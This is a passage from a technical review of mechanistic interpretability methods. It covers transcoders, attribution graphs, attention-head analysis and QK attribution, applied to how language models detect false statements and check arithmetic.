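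A feature's label is a poor substitute for this test. One of the most informative features for truthfulness in Gemma was in layer 9 and responded to place names. Palit and colleagues call it a falsehood detector because many of the false statements in their data pair a city with the wrong country, but true statements about cities contain place names too. Palit and colleagues also describe a feature in layer 1 in three different ways, as responding to academic institutions, to neutral encyclopedic statements, and to French text. Neither feature is good evidence that Gemma detects falsehood by layer 1 or layer 9.

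### Transcoders that skip steps

The layer at which a feature appears also depends on the transcoder. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues used per-layer transcoders and found a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced all of them with features in layer 1. This is a convenient summary if the later layers only strengthen the same information, but the cross-layer graph didn't show that some Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature and that the two groups then reinforced each other.

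Lange, Dearstyne and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a toy model in which the right answer is known. It has four inputs, each 1 or −1, and tests whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. Its first layer has four neurons, such as $e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b - 1)$, that detect the separate differences. The second layer combines them:

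$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly with no active features in the second. It had learned a lookup table in the first layer, with four features for the four inputs on which the answer is yes and four more for the remaining cases. An attribution graph would therefore place the combined test in the first layer, one step before the model performs it, yet the graph would contain no errors and have perfect scores. A per-layer transcoder on the same model found both steps.

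The usual training penalty encourages this. It grows with the length of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors, so the penalty is about $\sqrt{9} = 3$ for one feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers, but about 9 for nine separate features that each write to one layer. Once an early feature is active, having it write to later layers as well adds little to the penalty.

Lange and colleagues looked for signs of the same shortcut in real models. In GPT-2 Small, their cross-layer transcoder often had over three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contribution to the top token came from cross-layer features in layers 0 and 1, whereas per-layer features contributed about equally at every depth. The two Gemma transcoders came from different teams, so training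 differences could explain some of that gap. Palit and colleagues also used an open-source cross-layer transcoder for Gemma, probably the same one, so layer-0 features may be prominent in their toxicity graphs partly because of this bias.

The two tools can also give different accounts of the same behaviour. When Gemma completes a phrase from the MIT software license with "sell", the per-layer graph includes general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing them changed the prediction to "selling", and the same intervention had a similar effect on an invented license. The cross-layer graph has no counterpart to these features and suggests pure memorization. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that this could be right, since nobody knows the true circuit, but the intervention makes the cross-layer account harder to believe.

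Readers on the forum LessWrong raised reasonable objections. One argued that the license example might show only that this transcoder missed a middle-layer feature, and the reply was that the training penalty makes such misses systematic. Another reader had tried the fix described in the post as most promising, which penalizes each layer's decoder separately. In cross-layer transcoders for Qwen 3, it made little difference to how active features were spread across layers.

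The size of the problem probably varies by model. In Qwen3-8B-Base, Zhuo and colleagues found the most active features in layer 16 of 36, with both their own method and JumpReLU, whereas GPT-2's were concentrated in the first layer. But Qwen's layer 3 still had more features than its difficulty would suggest, and its last layer had fewer than one per token on average because earlier features handled part of that layer's computation.

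Part of the misdating can be avoided by keeping the terms of the edge formula separate instead of adding them up. A cross-layer transcoder learns to match each MLP's output separately, and the formula has one term for each layer $k$ that a feature writes to. In the toy model, the features sit in the first layer but write the final answer to the second layer's output. Separate terms would therefore correctly place the write in the second layer, but the intermediate step would still be missing.

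Per-layer transcoders can be unfaithful as well. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained one to imitate a layer that computes absolute values. When one input made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a special feature for it, although the original layer treated that input like any other. In a language model, a stock phrase such as "bananas are yellow" might also get its own transcoder feature, and a graph would then suggest that the model had memorized the phrase. Olah removed the special feature by also training the transcoder to match how the layer's output changes when its input changes slightly. He presents the work as preliminary.

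A more general check is to make the same change in the original and the rebuilt model and compare the effects. When Ameisen and colleagues did this, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Short steps in a graph are therefore more trustworthy than long ones. Per-layer transcoders seem safer for finding an onset, even though their longer paths are more likely to break where a feature is missing.

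### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even a faithful graph may not be the only good explanation. According to Palit and colleagues, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) showed that structurally different circuits can perform the same task.

Redundancy is one way this can happen. Suppose a falsehood feature switches on when its input exceeds 1.5, and components in layers 3, 5 and 6 each supply 1. Any two of them are enough, so there are three smallest circuits, two starting in layer 3 and one in layer 5. A search that stops at the first sufficient circuit could report either layer as the start. Before pruning, an attribution graph would list all three components, which helps in finding where a signal begins.

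Palit and colleagues report that their graphs differ from prompt to prompt but share a core set of features. The features that best predicted the probe's score appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. But a random feature is a weak baseline, and some of the truthfulness features were active in only 14 to 21 of 100 prompts. An onset found on one banana prompt therefore needs checking on many other prompts, ideally with a separate graph for each.

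### Available software

*Circuit-Tracer*, an open-source library by Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), builds and prunes attribution graphs for several open models. Palit and colleagues used it and have released their code for starting a graph from a probe. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a library for training cross-layer transcoders and computing attribution graphs from them. Zhuo and colleagues have released their transcoder for Qwen3-8B-Base.

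Building graphs takes fairly little compute once a transcoder exists. Palit and colleagues built about 10,400 for Gemma 2 2B on a single A100 graphics processor. Training a cross-layer transcoder takes far more compute, because each layer needs a decoder for itself and for every later layer, which comes to 666 decoders for a 36-layer model. A researcher without that much compute can use a released transcoder or, as Ameisen and colleagues point out, build the graph from per-layer transcoders or the model's own neurons.

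## How attention heads carry the signal between tokens

In the banana graph, head A carries a contribution of 2.7 from the "banana" feature to the mismatch feature when the color word is "red", but only 0.3 when it is "yellow". Splitting the head's output by source token shows where the difference comes from.

### Splitting a head's output by source token

A head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to, so its direct contribution to the signal has one term per source token:

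$$d \cdot o_t^{h} = \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}^{h}\, c_s^{h}, \qquad c_s^{h} = d \cdot W_{OV}^{h}\, x_s$$

The number $c_s^{h}$ is the value of the copied content. It is the amount the head would write along $d$ if it gave token $s$ all its attention. ($x_s$ is the normalized vector that the head reads.) For head A and the token "banana", the numbers are:

| Prompt | Attention to "banana" | Value of copied content | Contribution |
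|---|---|---|---|
| "red" (false) | 0.75 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| "yellow" (true) | 0.083 | 2.4 | 0.2 |

The attention changed between the two runs, but the copied content didn't, because everything before the color word is the same in both. The edge into the mismatch feature therefore changes in proportion to the attention. Its two values, 2.7 and 0.3, are the attention weights multiplied by 3.6. This doesn't explain what raised the attention, which depends on the head's QK circuit.

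If the source token comes after the point where the prompts diverge, the attention and the content can both change. A researcher can then split the difference in a token's contribution into two parts:

$$A^{+}c^{+} - A^{-}c^{-} = (A^{+} - A^{-})\,\frac{c^{+} + c^{-}}{2} + \frac{A^{+} + A^{-}}{2}\,(c^{+} - c^{-})$$

The plus and minus signs stand for the false and true prompts. The first term on the right is the part due to attention, and the second is the part due to content. For head A, these terms are 1.6 and 0.

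The same split works for an SAE feature, with the feature's encoder in place of $d$. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how direct feature attribution divides a feature's input by both head and source token.

A source token is a place in the text, and the vector there may hold much more than the word itself. When Claude 3.5 Haiku reads "Aunt Sally", for example, Kamath and colleagues found that attention heads write the information "last token was Aunt" at "Sally". A later head that attends to "Sally" could therefore be copying something about "Aunt". To find out, a researcher can rewrite the value of the copied content as

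$$c_s^{h} = \big(W_{OV}^{h\top} d\big) \cdot x_s$$

The vector in brackets is a new target direction at the source token. Projecting each earlier component's output at that token onto this direction shows which components wrote the content that the head copied.

### What an attention map leaves out

An attention map is a picture of the weights $A_{t,s}$, often drawn as lines between words. It doesn't show the content the head takes from each token. On the true prompt, head A puts 0.917 of its attention on tokens other than "banana", and together those tokens contribute nothing to the signal. A reader of the map would probably pick one of them as the head's main source.

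Maps like this are common because a head's attention weights must add up to 1, even when the head has nothing useful to copy. In that case, most of the weight often goes to the first token, which researchers call an *attention sink*. In the small model Pythia-160M, He and colleagues isolated one unit that attends to the marker at the start of the text.

Even away from attention sinks, a token with a large weight can contribute less to the signal than one with a small weight. A token with weight 0.9 and a content value of 0.1 contributes 0.09, while a token with weight 0.05 and a content value of 4 contributes 0.2. If the content value is negative, more attention lowers the signal.

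The best-known criticism of attention maps is Jain and Wallace's 2019 paper *Attention is not Explanation*. According to Mondal and Jagtap's *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), the paper set two requirements: attention weights should agree with other measures of which inputs matter, and very different weights shouldn't lead to the same prediction. The weights often agreed poorly with gradient-based measures, and Jain and Wallace could often shift attention to entirely different tokens with almost no effect on the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year, in *Attention is not not Explanation*, that attention weights depend on the rest of a trained model, so weights substituted after training may be ones the model would never produce. They also argued that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one. The original experiments mostly used recurrent networks with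 a single attention layer, so they are weaker evidence about transformers than the title suggests.

The source-token split helps explain the disagreement. If two tokens have the same $c_s$, attention can move from one to the other without changing the head's contribution. The attention weights then correctly record what the model did on that prompt, but they don't show that the particular token it attended to was necessary.

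Some methods combine the attention maps of all layers. According to Mondal and Jagtap, *attention rollout* multiplies the attention matrices together, while *attention flow* treats them as a network of pipes and finds the routes with the greatest capacity. Both correlated better with model predictions than raw attention did. But neither accounts for what the heads copy, so they can't trace a particular signal such as falsehood.

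### Relaying a signal or helping to create it

For finding the onset, it matters whether a head relays a finished signal from another token or helps to create one.

A head can carry the signal from a source token only if the signal is already readable there. Head A's source token, "banana", comes before the color word, so the signal can't be readable there yet. Head A therefore helps create the signal at "red".

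Now suppose a head in layer 9 attends from the last token of the prompt to the color word with a weight of 0.5 on both prompts, and copies the signal with no change other than scaling by that weight. After layer 8, the signal at the color word is 4.0 for "red" and 1.4 for "yellow", so the head delivers 2.0 and 0.7. The whole difference of 1.3 comes from content that was already at the color word. This head is a relay, so the next step is to trace the signal at the color word.

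To run the test on a real model, a researcher can collect the source token's activations on contrast pairs, just before the head's layer, then project them onto $W_{OV}^{\top} d$ and train a probe on them. The projection shows whether the head copies a difference that already exists. The probe shows whether the condition is linearly readable at the source token, even in a form that this head doesn't copy.

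The information a head copies can differ from the information that determines where it attends, as in a multiple-choice example from Kamath and colleagues. They asked Haiku for the year in which World War II ended and gave it three options, with the right answer, 1945, under B. The heads that carried "B" to the answer had attention scores that depended on "correct answer" features at the options. The model had therefore detected the correct option before these heads acted, and they passed that information on by attending to that option's tokens. The copied content alone might suggest that these heads determine which option is correct, because the letter B would be present at that option even if the year next to it were wrong.

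The same could happen at the attending token. An earlier layer might already have encoded the falsehood at "red" in some other format, causing head A to attend to "banana". Head A would then only be converting an existing signal into the direction $d$. The zero reading after layer 4 measures only the signal along $d$, so a linear probe at "red" after that layer is a useful extra check.

A head can also change information while copying it. Haiku completes the French sentence for "The opposite of 'small' is" with "grand", and its attribution graph has edges from features for "small" to features for "large". Kamath and colleagues found that a limited set of heads carries these edges, which fits their earlier guess that some heads reverse a word's meaning. If no "large" feature is active at the word for "small", the reversal must happen in the heads' OV circuits or later.

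Some published features would be good candidates for the test. *Progress on Attention*, a collection of preliminary results by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, describes an attention feature that responds to surprising items. In a list of 1s with a few 2s, it attends to the 2s, and in repetitive code it attends to the first place where the pattern breaks. The model may already represent the odd item as surprising before the attention step, or the attention step may pick it out. A probe at the odd item, before that step, would help distinguish these two cases.

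### Head loadings

An edge in an attribution graph can run through several heads at once. To see which ones matter, Kamath and colleagues calculate a *head loading* for each. For a source feature $s$ at token $p$ and a target feature $t$ at token $q$ in the next layer, the loading of head $h$ is

$$L_h = z_s\, z_t\, \big(v_t^{\top} W_{OV}^{h}\, v_s\big)\, A_{q,p}^{h}$$

where $z_s$ and $z_t$ are the features' activations and $v_s$ and $v_t$ their decoder vectors. The term in brackets measures how strongly the head turns the source feature's direction into the target feature's direction. The last term is the attention weight. Adding up the loadings of all heads gives the part of the edge that attention carries. The rest goes through the MLP or simply stays in the residual stream.

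A head loading is a source-token split for a single pair of features. The two features' activations are the same for every head on an edge, so they don't affect how the heads compare. A head may have a high loading because it attends strongly to the source token or because its OV circuit matches the two features well. Loadings can be negative, so a head's percentage of an edge is sometimes misleading, as in the component table.

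Loadings can show that many edges belong to one mechanism. In the graph for a prompt that mentions Aunt Sally and ends in "Aunt", many edges connect features at the first "Aunt" to features at the first "Sally". Most of them link an "Aunt" feature to a "last token was Aunt" feature, and the same small group of heads carries nearly all the strong edges.

A high loading doesn't mean the model depends on that head. For the step that carries "Sally" to the end of the prompt, Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all heads to change the prediction. When they stopped the other heads from adjusting their attention, intervening on fewer than half as many heads was enough. They suspect that later heads compensate when an earlier one stops attending. Loadings from a single run can't show this compensation.

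### Chains of heads

The formula for head loadings only works if the two features are one layer apart. Transcoder graphs have edges that span many more layers, so a signal can pass through several heads along a single edge. It might go from "banana" to "is" through a head in layer 2, and from "is" to "red" through a head in layer 5.

The number of routes a signal can take grows exponentially with the number of layers it spans. GPT-2 Small has 12 heads in each layer, and information can also skip the attention layer by staying in the residual stream, which makes 13 options per layer. That gives $13^3 = 2{,}197$ sequences over three layers and about 138 billion over ten. There are even more routes than sequences, because each sequence can pass through different intermediate tokens. The backward pass that calculates an edge gives only the total over all routes, and splitting that total into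 separate routes takes more computation. Cross-layer transcoders don't help, because they replace only the MLPs.

One way around this is to ask how much of an edge passes through a given head, whatever the rest of the route. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, calculate the edge twice, once normally and once with all routes through the head blocked, and take the difference:

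$$a(h) = E_{s \to t} - E_{s \to t}^{\text{without } h}$$

This avoids listing the routes, but the scores can overlap. If an edge has weight 1 and all of it passes through one head in layer 2 and then another in layer 5, each head gets a score of 1, so the scores add up to 2. Unlike head loadings, then, the scores don't divide an edge into shares.

Kamath and colleagues instead use *checkpointing*, which places features between the layers so that no edge can cross more than one attention layer. In a model with 12 heads per layer, attention then contributes at most 12 terms to each edge, however deep the model is. They tried three ways of doing this:

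- **Multitoken transcoders** replace an attention layer with features that move from one token to another. Each feature has its own fixed mixture of the original heads' attention patterns.
- **SAEs on attention outputs** add features at the output of each attention layer, alongside the transcoder features for the MLPs.
- **SAEs on the residual stream** describe the whole stream after every layer, and edges connect features in adjacent layers.

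They chose the third option because the errors of the other two build up in the stream from layer to layer, until error nodes dominate the graph. The third option makes attention clearer, but edges now pass through the model's real MLPs, whose response to a feature isn't linear. An edge may therefore be hard to interpret or hold only for the prompt under study.

Checkpointing also makes graphs longer. A falsehood signal that stays unchanged in the residual stream for ten layers can appear as a chain of ten features, which breaks if the SAE at any one of those layers fails to capture it.

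SAEs on attention outputs have a smaller benefit, which is that they show the layer and token at which an attention step took place. A graph built only from transcoders doesn't show this. Jermyn and colleagues found the addition moderately useful, but less than they had expected, because the added features were often easy to guess from the existing graph. But tracing where a signal first appears requires knowing the layer and token.

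Kim, Kim and colleagues also applied the idea to a vision transformer. They described the model with about 6,600 residual stream features across all layers, and reported that this greatly simplified its circuits.

### Training a model to use less attention

A different approach is to change the model so there is less attention to explain. Draye and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small transformer that adds two-digit numbers. An ordinary version spread information about each digit over all token positions. A version trained with a penalty on attention attended first to the digits it had to add, then to the carried digit only when there was one.

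To do the same for existing language models, they add a gate to every possible connection between two tokens. The gate is open or closed at random, with a probability that depends on the match between the query $q_i$ of the attending token and the key $k_j$ of the attended one:

$$G_{ij} \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)\big), \qquad o_i = \sum_j G_{ij}\, A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $v_j$ is the value vector the head takes from token $j$. A closed gate blocks the connection completely, whereas ordinary softmax always leaves a small weight. The remaining weights don't have to add up to 1, so a head with nothing to copy can close all its gates and doesn't need an attention sink.

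Training minimizes the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss below a chosen limit. The penalty on open gates increases while the loss is under the limit and decreases when the loss goes over. The limit was 3.50 for GPT-2, whose original loss was 3.48, and 2.29 for the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo, whose original loss was 2.25. After training, GPT-2 used 0.22% of its attention connections and OLMo used 0.44%.

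To measure the effect on tracing, Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for both the sparse and the original GPT-2 and compared ten attribution graphs. In the sparse model, accounting for 90% of an edge took, on average, 16.1 times fewer key-query pairs (a head together with the two tokens it connects) and 3.4 times fewer heads. Calculating each graph took minutes instead of hours, because a closed connection has a score of exactly zero.

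The 16-fold reduction is much smaller than the reduction in open connections, presumably because most pairs in the original model already contributed little to any particular edge. It still makes a practical difference. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model accounted for 80% of the connection between features for "large" and the answer "small", while the original model needed more than forty. The five heads all read from the same token and wrote directly to the last one, so there were no chains to trace.

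The gain also appeared without transcoders. On a task that required copying a letter from earlier in the prompt, 9 heads explained 90% of the sparse GPT-2's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 heads in the original. Across the tasks tested on GPT-2 and OLMo, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

The main limitation for locating detection is that the sparse model is a different model from the original. Draye and colleagues say that training lets it reorganize its connections. It may therefore detect falsehood at a different layer or token, even if its loss and benchmark results are similar. A researcher could use the sparse model to form a hypothesis and then check it in the original. The GPT-2 version was also trained on sequences of only 64 tokens, so it gives little indication of how the method works on long prompts.

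### Splitting heads into smaller units

A few well-known attention heads may compute an understandable relation between tokens, which would let researchers interpret them directly, but most heads in GPT-2 Small seem to have several unrelated roles. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2026 paper, takes the broader view that researchers can usually interpret an attention layer directly because it computes such a relation.

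Several heads can also share one role, which researchers call *attention superposition*. Jermyn and colleagues tested for this with their multitoken transcoders on an 18-layer model. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. The features also looked worse on inspection and more often connected tokens that seemed unrelated. A head loading on one prompt may therefore describe only part of a mechanism.

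*Low-Rank Sparse Attention*, or Lorsa, tries to find the whole units. He and colleagues train a replacement for each attention layer that has far more heads than the original, of which only a few are active at each token. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 32,000 Lorsa heads replace the 32 original heads in a layer, with 128 active per token. Each Lorsa head reads one direction $w_v$ at the source token and writes one direction at the attending token, so its activation is a single number:

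$$z_t = \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\,(w_v \cdot x_s)$$

A Lorsa head's activation is already split by source token, so a researcher can see directly which tokens supplied it without adding up the contributions of several heads.

About a quarter of the Lorsa heads that He and colleagues found were spread over more than one original attention head. One of them, which predicts "you" when the word has appeared in a similar context before, drew almost equally on two original heads in the same layer of Pythia-160M. Other Lorsa heads each handle a small part of a task. When Llama processes "36+62=", three of them carry the first number to the last token. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 activates all three.

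Lorsa heads are about as easy to interpret as SAE features. In 24 layer-by-layer comparisons using automatic descriptions, Lorsa scored higher in six and lower in three, with no significant difference in the other fifteen. However, each replacement layer has eight times as many parameters as the original. In the 2026 conference version of the paper, He and colleagues also report a first attempt to make a whole toy transformer sparse, which produced clean circuits.

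He and colleagues' team, OpenMOSS at Fudan University, has since combined Lorsa with transcoders for the MLPs. The team calls the result a *complete replacement model* because it covers attention as well as MLPs. In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that the interpretability website Neuronpedia could generate attribution graphs from a complete replacement model for Qwen3-1.7B. These graphs show attention steps as separate nodes. Selecting one lists the pairs of features that contributed most to its attention (Neuronpedia, *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*).

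For a falsehood signal, such a graph could show the step from "banana" to "red" as a node with a visible source token, rather than leaving it implicit in an edge. Neither the announcement nor the accompanying page gives figures for how accurately the replacement reproduces Qwen's activations, so it is sensible to check the reconstruction error on the prompt being studied before relying on a graph.

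Even if Lorsa's outputs are accurate, its heads could move the right information for a different reason than the heads they replace. Lorsa learns its own query and key weights, and He and colleagues show that these aren't simply copies of the original model's. Multitoken transcoders avoid this risk by reusing the original attention patterns, but that also means they can't explain how those patterns arise.

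## Why a head attends where it does

Head A gives "banana" an attention weight of 0.75 when the color word is "red" and 0.083 when it is "yellow". This difference accounts for the head's whole contribution to the falsehood signal, but the attribution graph treats attention weights as fixed. The graph therefore attributes little of the signal to the "red" feature, even though changing "yellow" to "red" raised the weight.

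### Expanding the attention score

The softmax makes attention weights awkward to split, but the score that goes into it is easier. The score multiplies the vector at the attending token by the vector at the attended token, so if each vector is a sum of parts, the score is a sum over pairs of parts. Suppose an SAE describes the stream at both tokens:

$$x_t = b + \sum_i z_i v_i + \varepsilon_t, \qquad x_s = b + \sum_j z'_j v_j + \varepsilon_s$$

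Here $b$ is the SAE's constant vector, $z_i$ and $z'_j$ are the feature activations at the two tokens, and $\varepsilon$ is the reconstruction error. Multiplying out gives

$$S_{t,s} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\Big[\sum_{i,j} z_i z'_j\, v_i^{\top} W_{QK} v_j + \sum_j z'_j\, b^{\top} W_{QK} v_j + \sum_i z_i\, v_i^{\top} W_{QK} b + b^{\top} W_{QK} b + E\Big]$$

where $E$ collects the five products that contain an error. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* writes out the feature and bias terms. Kamath and colleagues also include the error, and call the resulting list of terms *QK attribution*. If the model normalizes the stream before the head reads it, they first pass the feature vectors through a linear version of that step.

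The first sum has one term for each pair of features, one on the query side at the attending token and one on the key side at the attended token. The weights determine how strongly the two interact. If either feature is inactive, the term is zero.

The second sum describes what kinds of token the head tends to attend to in any context, since it doesn't depend on the attending token's features. In the multiple-choice example about World War II, Kamath and colleagues found a term of this kind for "correct answer" features, which suggests that those heads tend to attend to correct answers even when the prompt contains no multiple-choice question.

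The remaining two bias terms are the same for every attended token, apart from differences in normalization. They raise or lower all the scores together, which doesn't change the softmax output. Either term can therefore be large enough to rank high in a list of terms and still have almost no effect on where the head attends.

Shortly before the idea got its current name, *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) split attention scores into pairs of learned features in Othello-GPT, a small model trained on moves from the board game Othello.

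### The score in the banana example

For head A, attending from the color word to "banana", the invented terms are:

| | "red" (false) | "yellow" (true) |
|---|---|---|
| Bias terms | −0.65 | −0.65 |
| Color feature with "banana" feature | 1.75 | −1.75 |
| Score | 1.10 | −2.40 |
| Exponential of the score | 3.00 | 0.091 |
| Attention weight | 0.75 | 0.083 |

The exponentials for all other tokens add up to 1 on each prompt, so the weight on "banana" is $3.00/4.00 = 0.75$ on one prompt and $0.091/1.091 = 0.083$ on the other.

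Two terms of equal size can change the weight by different amounts. With the bias alone, the weight would be 0.34. The red–banana term raises it by 0.41, and the yellow–banana term lowers it by only 0.26, because the weight can't fall below zero.

Now let $c$ be 1 for "red" and −1 for "yellow", and let $f$ be 1 for "banana" and −1 for "tomato". If the head treats tomatoes in the mirror-image way, its score is

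$$S = -0.65 + 1.75\, c f$$

A yellow tomato then gets 1.10 and a red one −2.40, so the head attends strongly to the fruit only in the two false statements. The attention score can separate these four cases because it multiplies a number for the fruit by a number for the color, whereas adding the two numbers could not separate them.

To write a general falsehood signal, the head also has to copy something that "banana" and "tomato" have in common, perhaps just that each is a noun with properties. If it copied something specific to bananas, attending to "tomato" would not produce the same signal.

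### Concordance and discordance heads

Kamath and colleagues found roughly this arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku when they traced its answers to the yellow and red versions of the banana question. They found no clear evidence for their initial guess that the model first determines that bananas are yellow and then compares that with the stated color.

Tracing back from "No" on the red prompt led to a feature for false statements about equalities, and then to one for discordant statements. On the yellow prompt, tracing back from "Yes" led to a "correct answer" feature, and then to one for plausible properties of things. The discordant-statement and plausible-property features were each active on only one of the prompts.

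One step further back, both features received strong input from the "banana" token, partly from "banana" features and partly from generic ones such as "nouns after descriptors". The inputs differed somewhat between the prompts, but the differences did not explain why one prompt led to "plausible" and the other to "discordant".

The head loadings differed between the two prompts. One set of heads, which Kamath and colleagues call *concordance heads*, carried the connection on the yellow prompt, and another set, the *discordance heads*, carried it on the red prompt. QK attribution explained this difference by showing that banana–yellow pairs raised the scores of the concordance heads and lowered those of the discordance heads, while banana–red pairs did the reverse. Once a head attends to "banana", its OV circuit turns information at that word into a "plausible property" or "discordant statement"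 feature at the color word. Head A in the invented example is a discordance head.

The heads' weights support this account without relying on SAE features. The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ were mostly positive for concordance heads and mostly negative for discordance heads. The matrix only scales an eigenvector $v$, by a factor $\lambda$, so if both tokens have the vector $v$, the score is proportional to $v^{\top} W_{QK}\, v = \lambda \lVert v \rVert^2$. Heads with positive eigenvalues therefore tend to attend to tokens that resemble the current one, and heads with negative eigenvalues tend to avoid such tokens.

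The published results don't settle where the knowledge that bananas are yellow comes in. If a concordance head works by similarity, the vector at "banana" may already contain something yellow-like, which earlier layers added when they processed the word. The model would then have retrieved the color, but not as a separate step after reading the question. Or the head's own weights may link "banana" and "yellow". Kamath and colleagues say that what the OV circuit uses as its input also needs more work.

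The same heads check simple sums. Haiku answers "Yes" to "18+5=23?" and "No" to "18+6=23?". The concordance heads attended more from "23" to the second number when it was 5, and the discordance heads did so when it was 6. The relevant query-side features respond to numbers separated by an interval of 5. Their interaction with "5" raised the concordance heads' scores and lowered the discordance heads' scores, and their interaction with "6" had the opposite effects. Again, there was no clear evidence that the model first computes 23 or 24 and then compares it with the stated answer.

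### Flipping the answer

Kamath and colleagues tested the account on the yellow prompt by changing only the query-side input to these heads. They strengthened one "red" feature and weakened one "yellow" feature. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and at moderate strengths the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". This is good evidence for the QK part of the account, since the prompt still contained "yellow" and the rest of the model still had access to it.

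They also scaled the heads' outputs directly. Scaling a single concordance or discordance head was enough to flip the answer, and scaling several together had a stronger effect. That result is harder to interpret because, if a head writes "discordant statement", amplifying its output far enough would probably produce "No" even if the head normally contributes little.

Turning "No" into "Yes" through the concordance heads took larger interventions than turning "Yes" into "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that an answer has to meet more conditions to count as correct than to count as wrong. Several concordance heads might each check one aspect of the statement, while one discordance head can be a strong sign that something is wrong. They compare this with a person who rejects 24×4 = 1023331 from its size alone.

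The idea is plausible, but the asymmetry could have simpler explanations. Haiku may have been more confident in its "No" than in its "Yes", which would make the "No" harder to flip. Concordance heads may also have smaller outputs, so scaling them by the same multiple would add less to the residual stream. A fair comparison of the two directions would measure the size of the change in the stream and the model's starting preference. Kamath and colleagues call their conclusion about these heads preliminary, and they don't report which layers the heads are in or how often the flips work across prompts.

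### What this means for the onset

A head computes attention scores internally and does not write them to the residual stream. Before head A acts, the stream represents the color at "red" and the fruit at "banana". The mismatch between them first appears in head A's attention score, and other components can read it only after the head's output adds it to the stream.

The falsehood signal may therefore have no direction in the residual stream before that head writes. No probe at "red" before layer 5 could detect it unless an earlier head had already brought information about bananas there. In that case, tracing further back would lead only to separate features for the color and the fruit, rather than to a fainter version of the signal.

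In this case, the best description of the onset includes the layer and head, the two tokens the head connects, and the pairs of features that set their attention score. "Layer 5 at the color word" is correct but leaves out the comparison between the two tokens.

QK attribution can also show whether the head itself makes the comparison. If the query-side features in the largest terms respond to "red" in any sentence, the head probably does. If they respond to "odd color for the thing described", an earlier component has already made the comparison, and the signal first appears before this head.

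The sum 18+5 is an intermediate case. The feature at "23" that represents numbers 5 apart presumably depends on information from "18", so an earlier head must have connected those two numbers. But the feature is active whether the second number is 5 or 6, so the comparison needs a second step to distinguish the correct sum from the incorrect one.

### Consistency heads in open models

Anyone with access to a model's weights can look for similar heads. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) studied how four small open models check arithmetic. Each prompt contained a short word problem and a worked solution, such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", and ended with "The above reasoning is". The models had to continue with a word like "valid" or "invalid". When a solution contained an error, it was either in the sum ("5 + 8 = 16") or in the final answer ("Jane has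 16 apples").

They used *edge attribution patching* to search for the connections that mattered. This method uses gradients to estimate how much the output would change if a connection carried its value from the other prompt in the pair. Fewer than 0.1% of connections were enough to reproduce each model's preference between the two answers. Most of these were in the middle layers, at the position of the final number in the solution.

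Several attention heads there compare the two written numbers. Head 2 in layer 12 of Qwen2.5-1.5B attends from a digit of the final answer to the corresponding digit of the sum when the two match. All the numbers lay between 10 and 19, so only the second digits could differ. Bertolazzi and colleagues call heads like this *consistency heads*. They also found heads that attend more when the digits differ, which resemble Haiku's discordance heads.

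Consistency heads have an obvious blind spot. If the sum and the final answer contain the same error, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", the written numbers agree. The table shows where the heads are and how often each model classified both the incorrect solution and its correct counterpart correctly:

| Model | Layers with consistency heads | Error in the sum only | Same error in both places |
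|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (28 layers) | 12, 13 | 60.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (28 layers) | 13 | 99.0% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B (28 layers) | 4, 5, 7, 8, 10 | 87.7% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini (32 layers) | 10, 14, 16 | 89.5% | 41.0% |

The math model had the most striking results. It was nearly perfect when the two numbers disagreed but failed almost completely when they agreed, even though all four models could complete the equation with the correct sum every time.

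Bertolazzi and colleagues explain this by timing. They trained linear probes to read the correct sum from the stream, and these generally succeeded only in the higher layers, after the consistency heads had acted. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, they then took the activation at the first digit of the sum after layer 22 and added it at the second digit in layer 1. Accuracy on the repeated errors rose by around 81% (presumably percentage points, since it started at 12%), with little loss on the other errors. Similar changes also helped the other models, though Llama less. So the models had the information they needed, but too late for the consistency heads to use it. Phi-3-Mini fits the timing explanation fairly well, because its probes already did moderately well in the middle layers and it made the fewest mistakes on repeated errors. The math model doesn't fit as well, since its probes also did moderately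 well in the middle layers.

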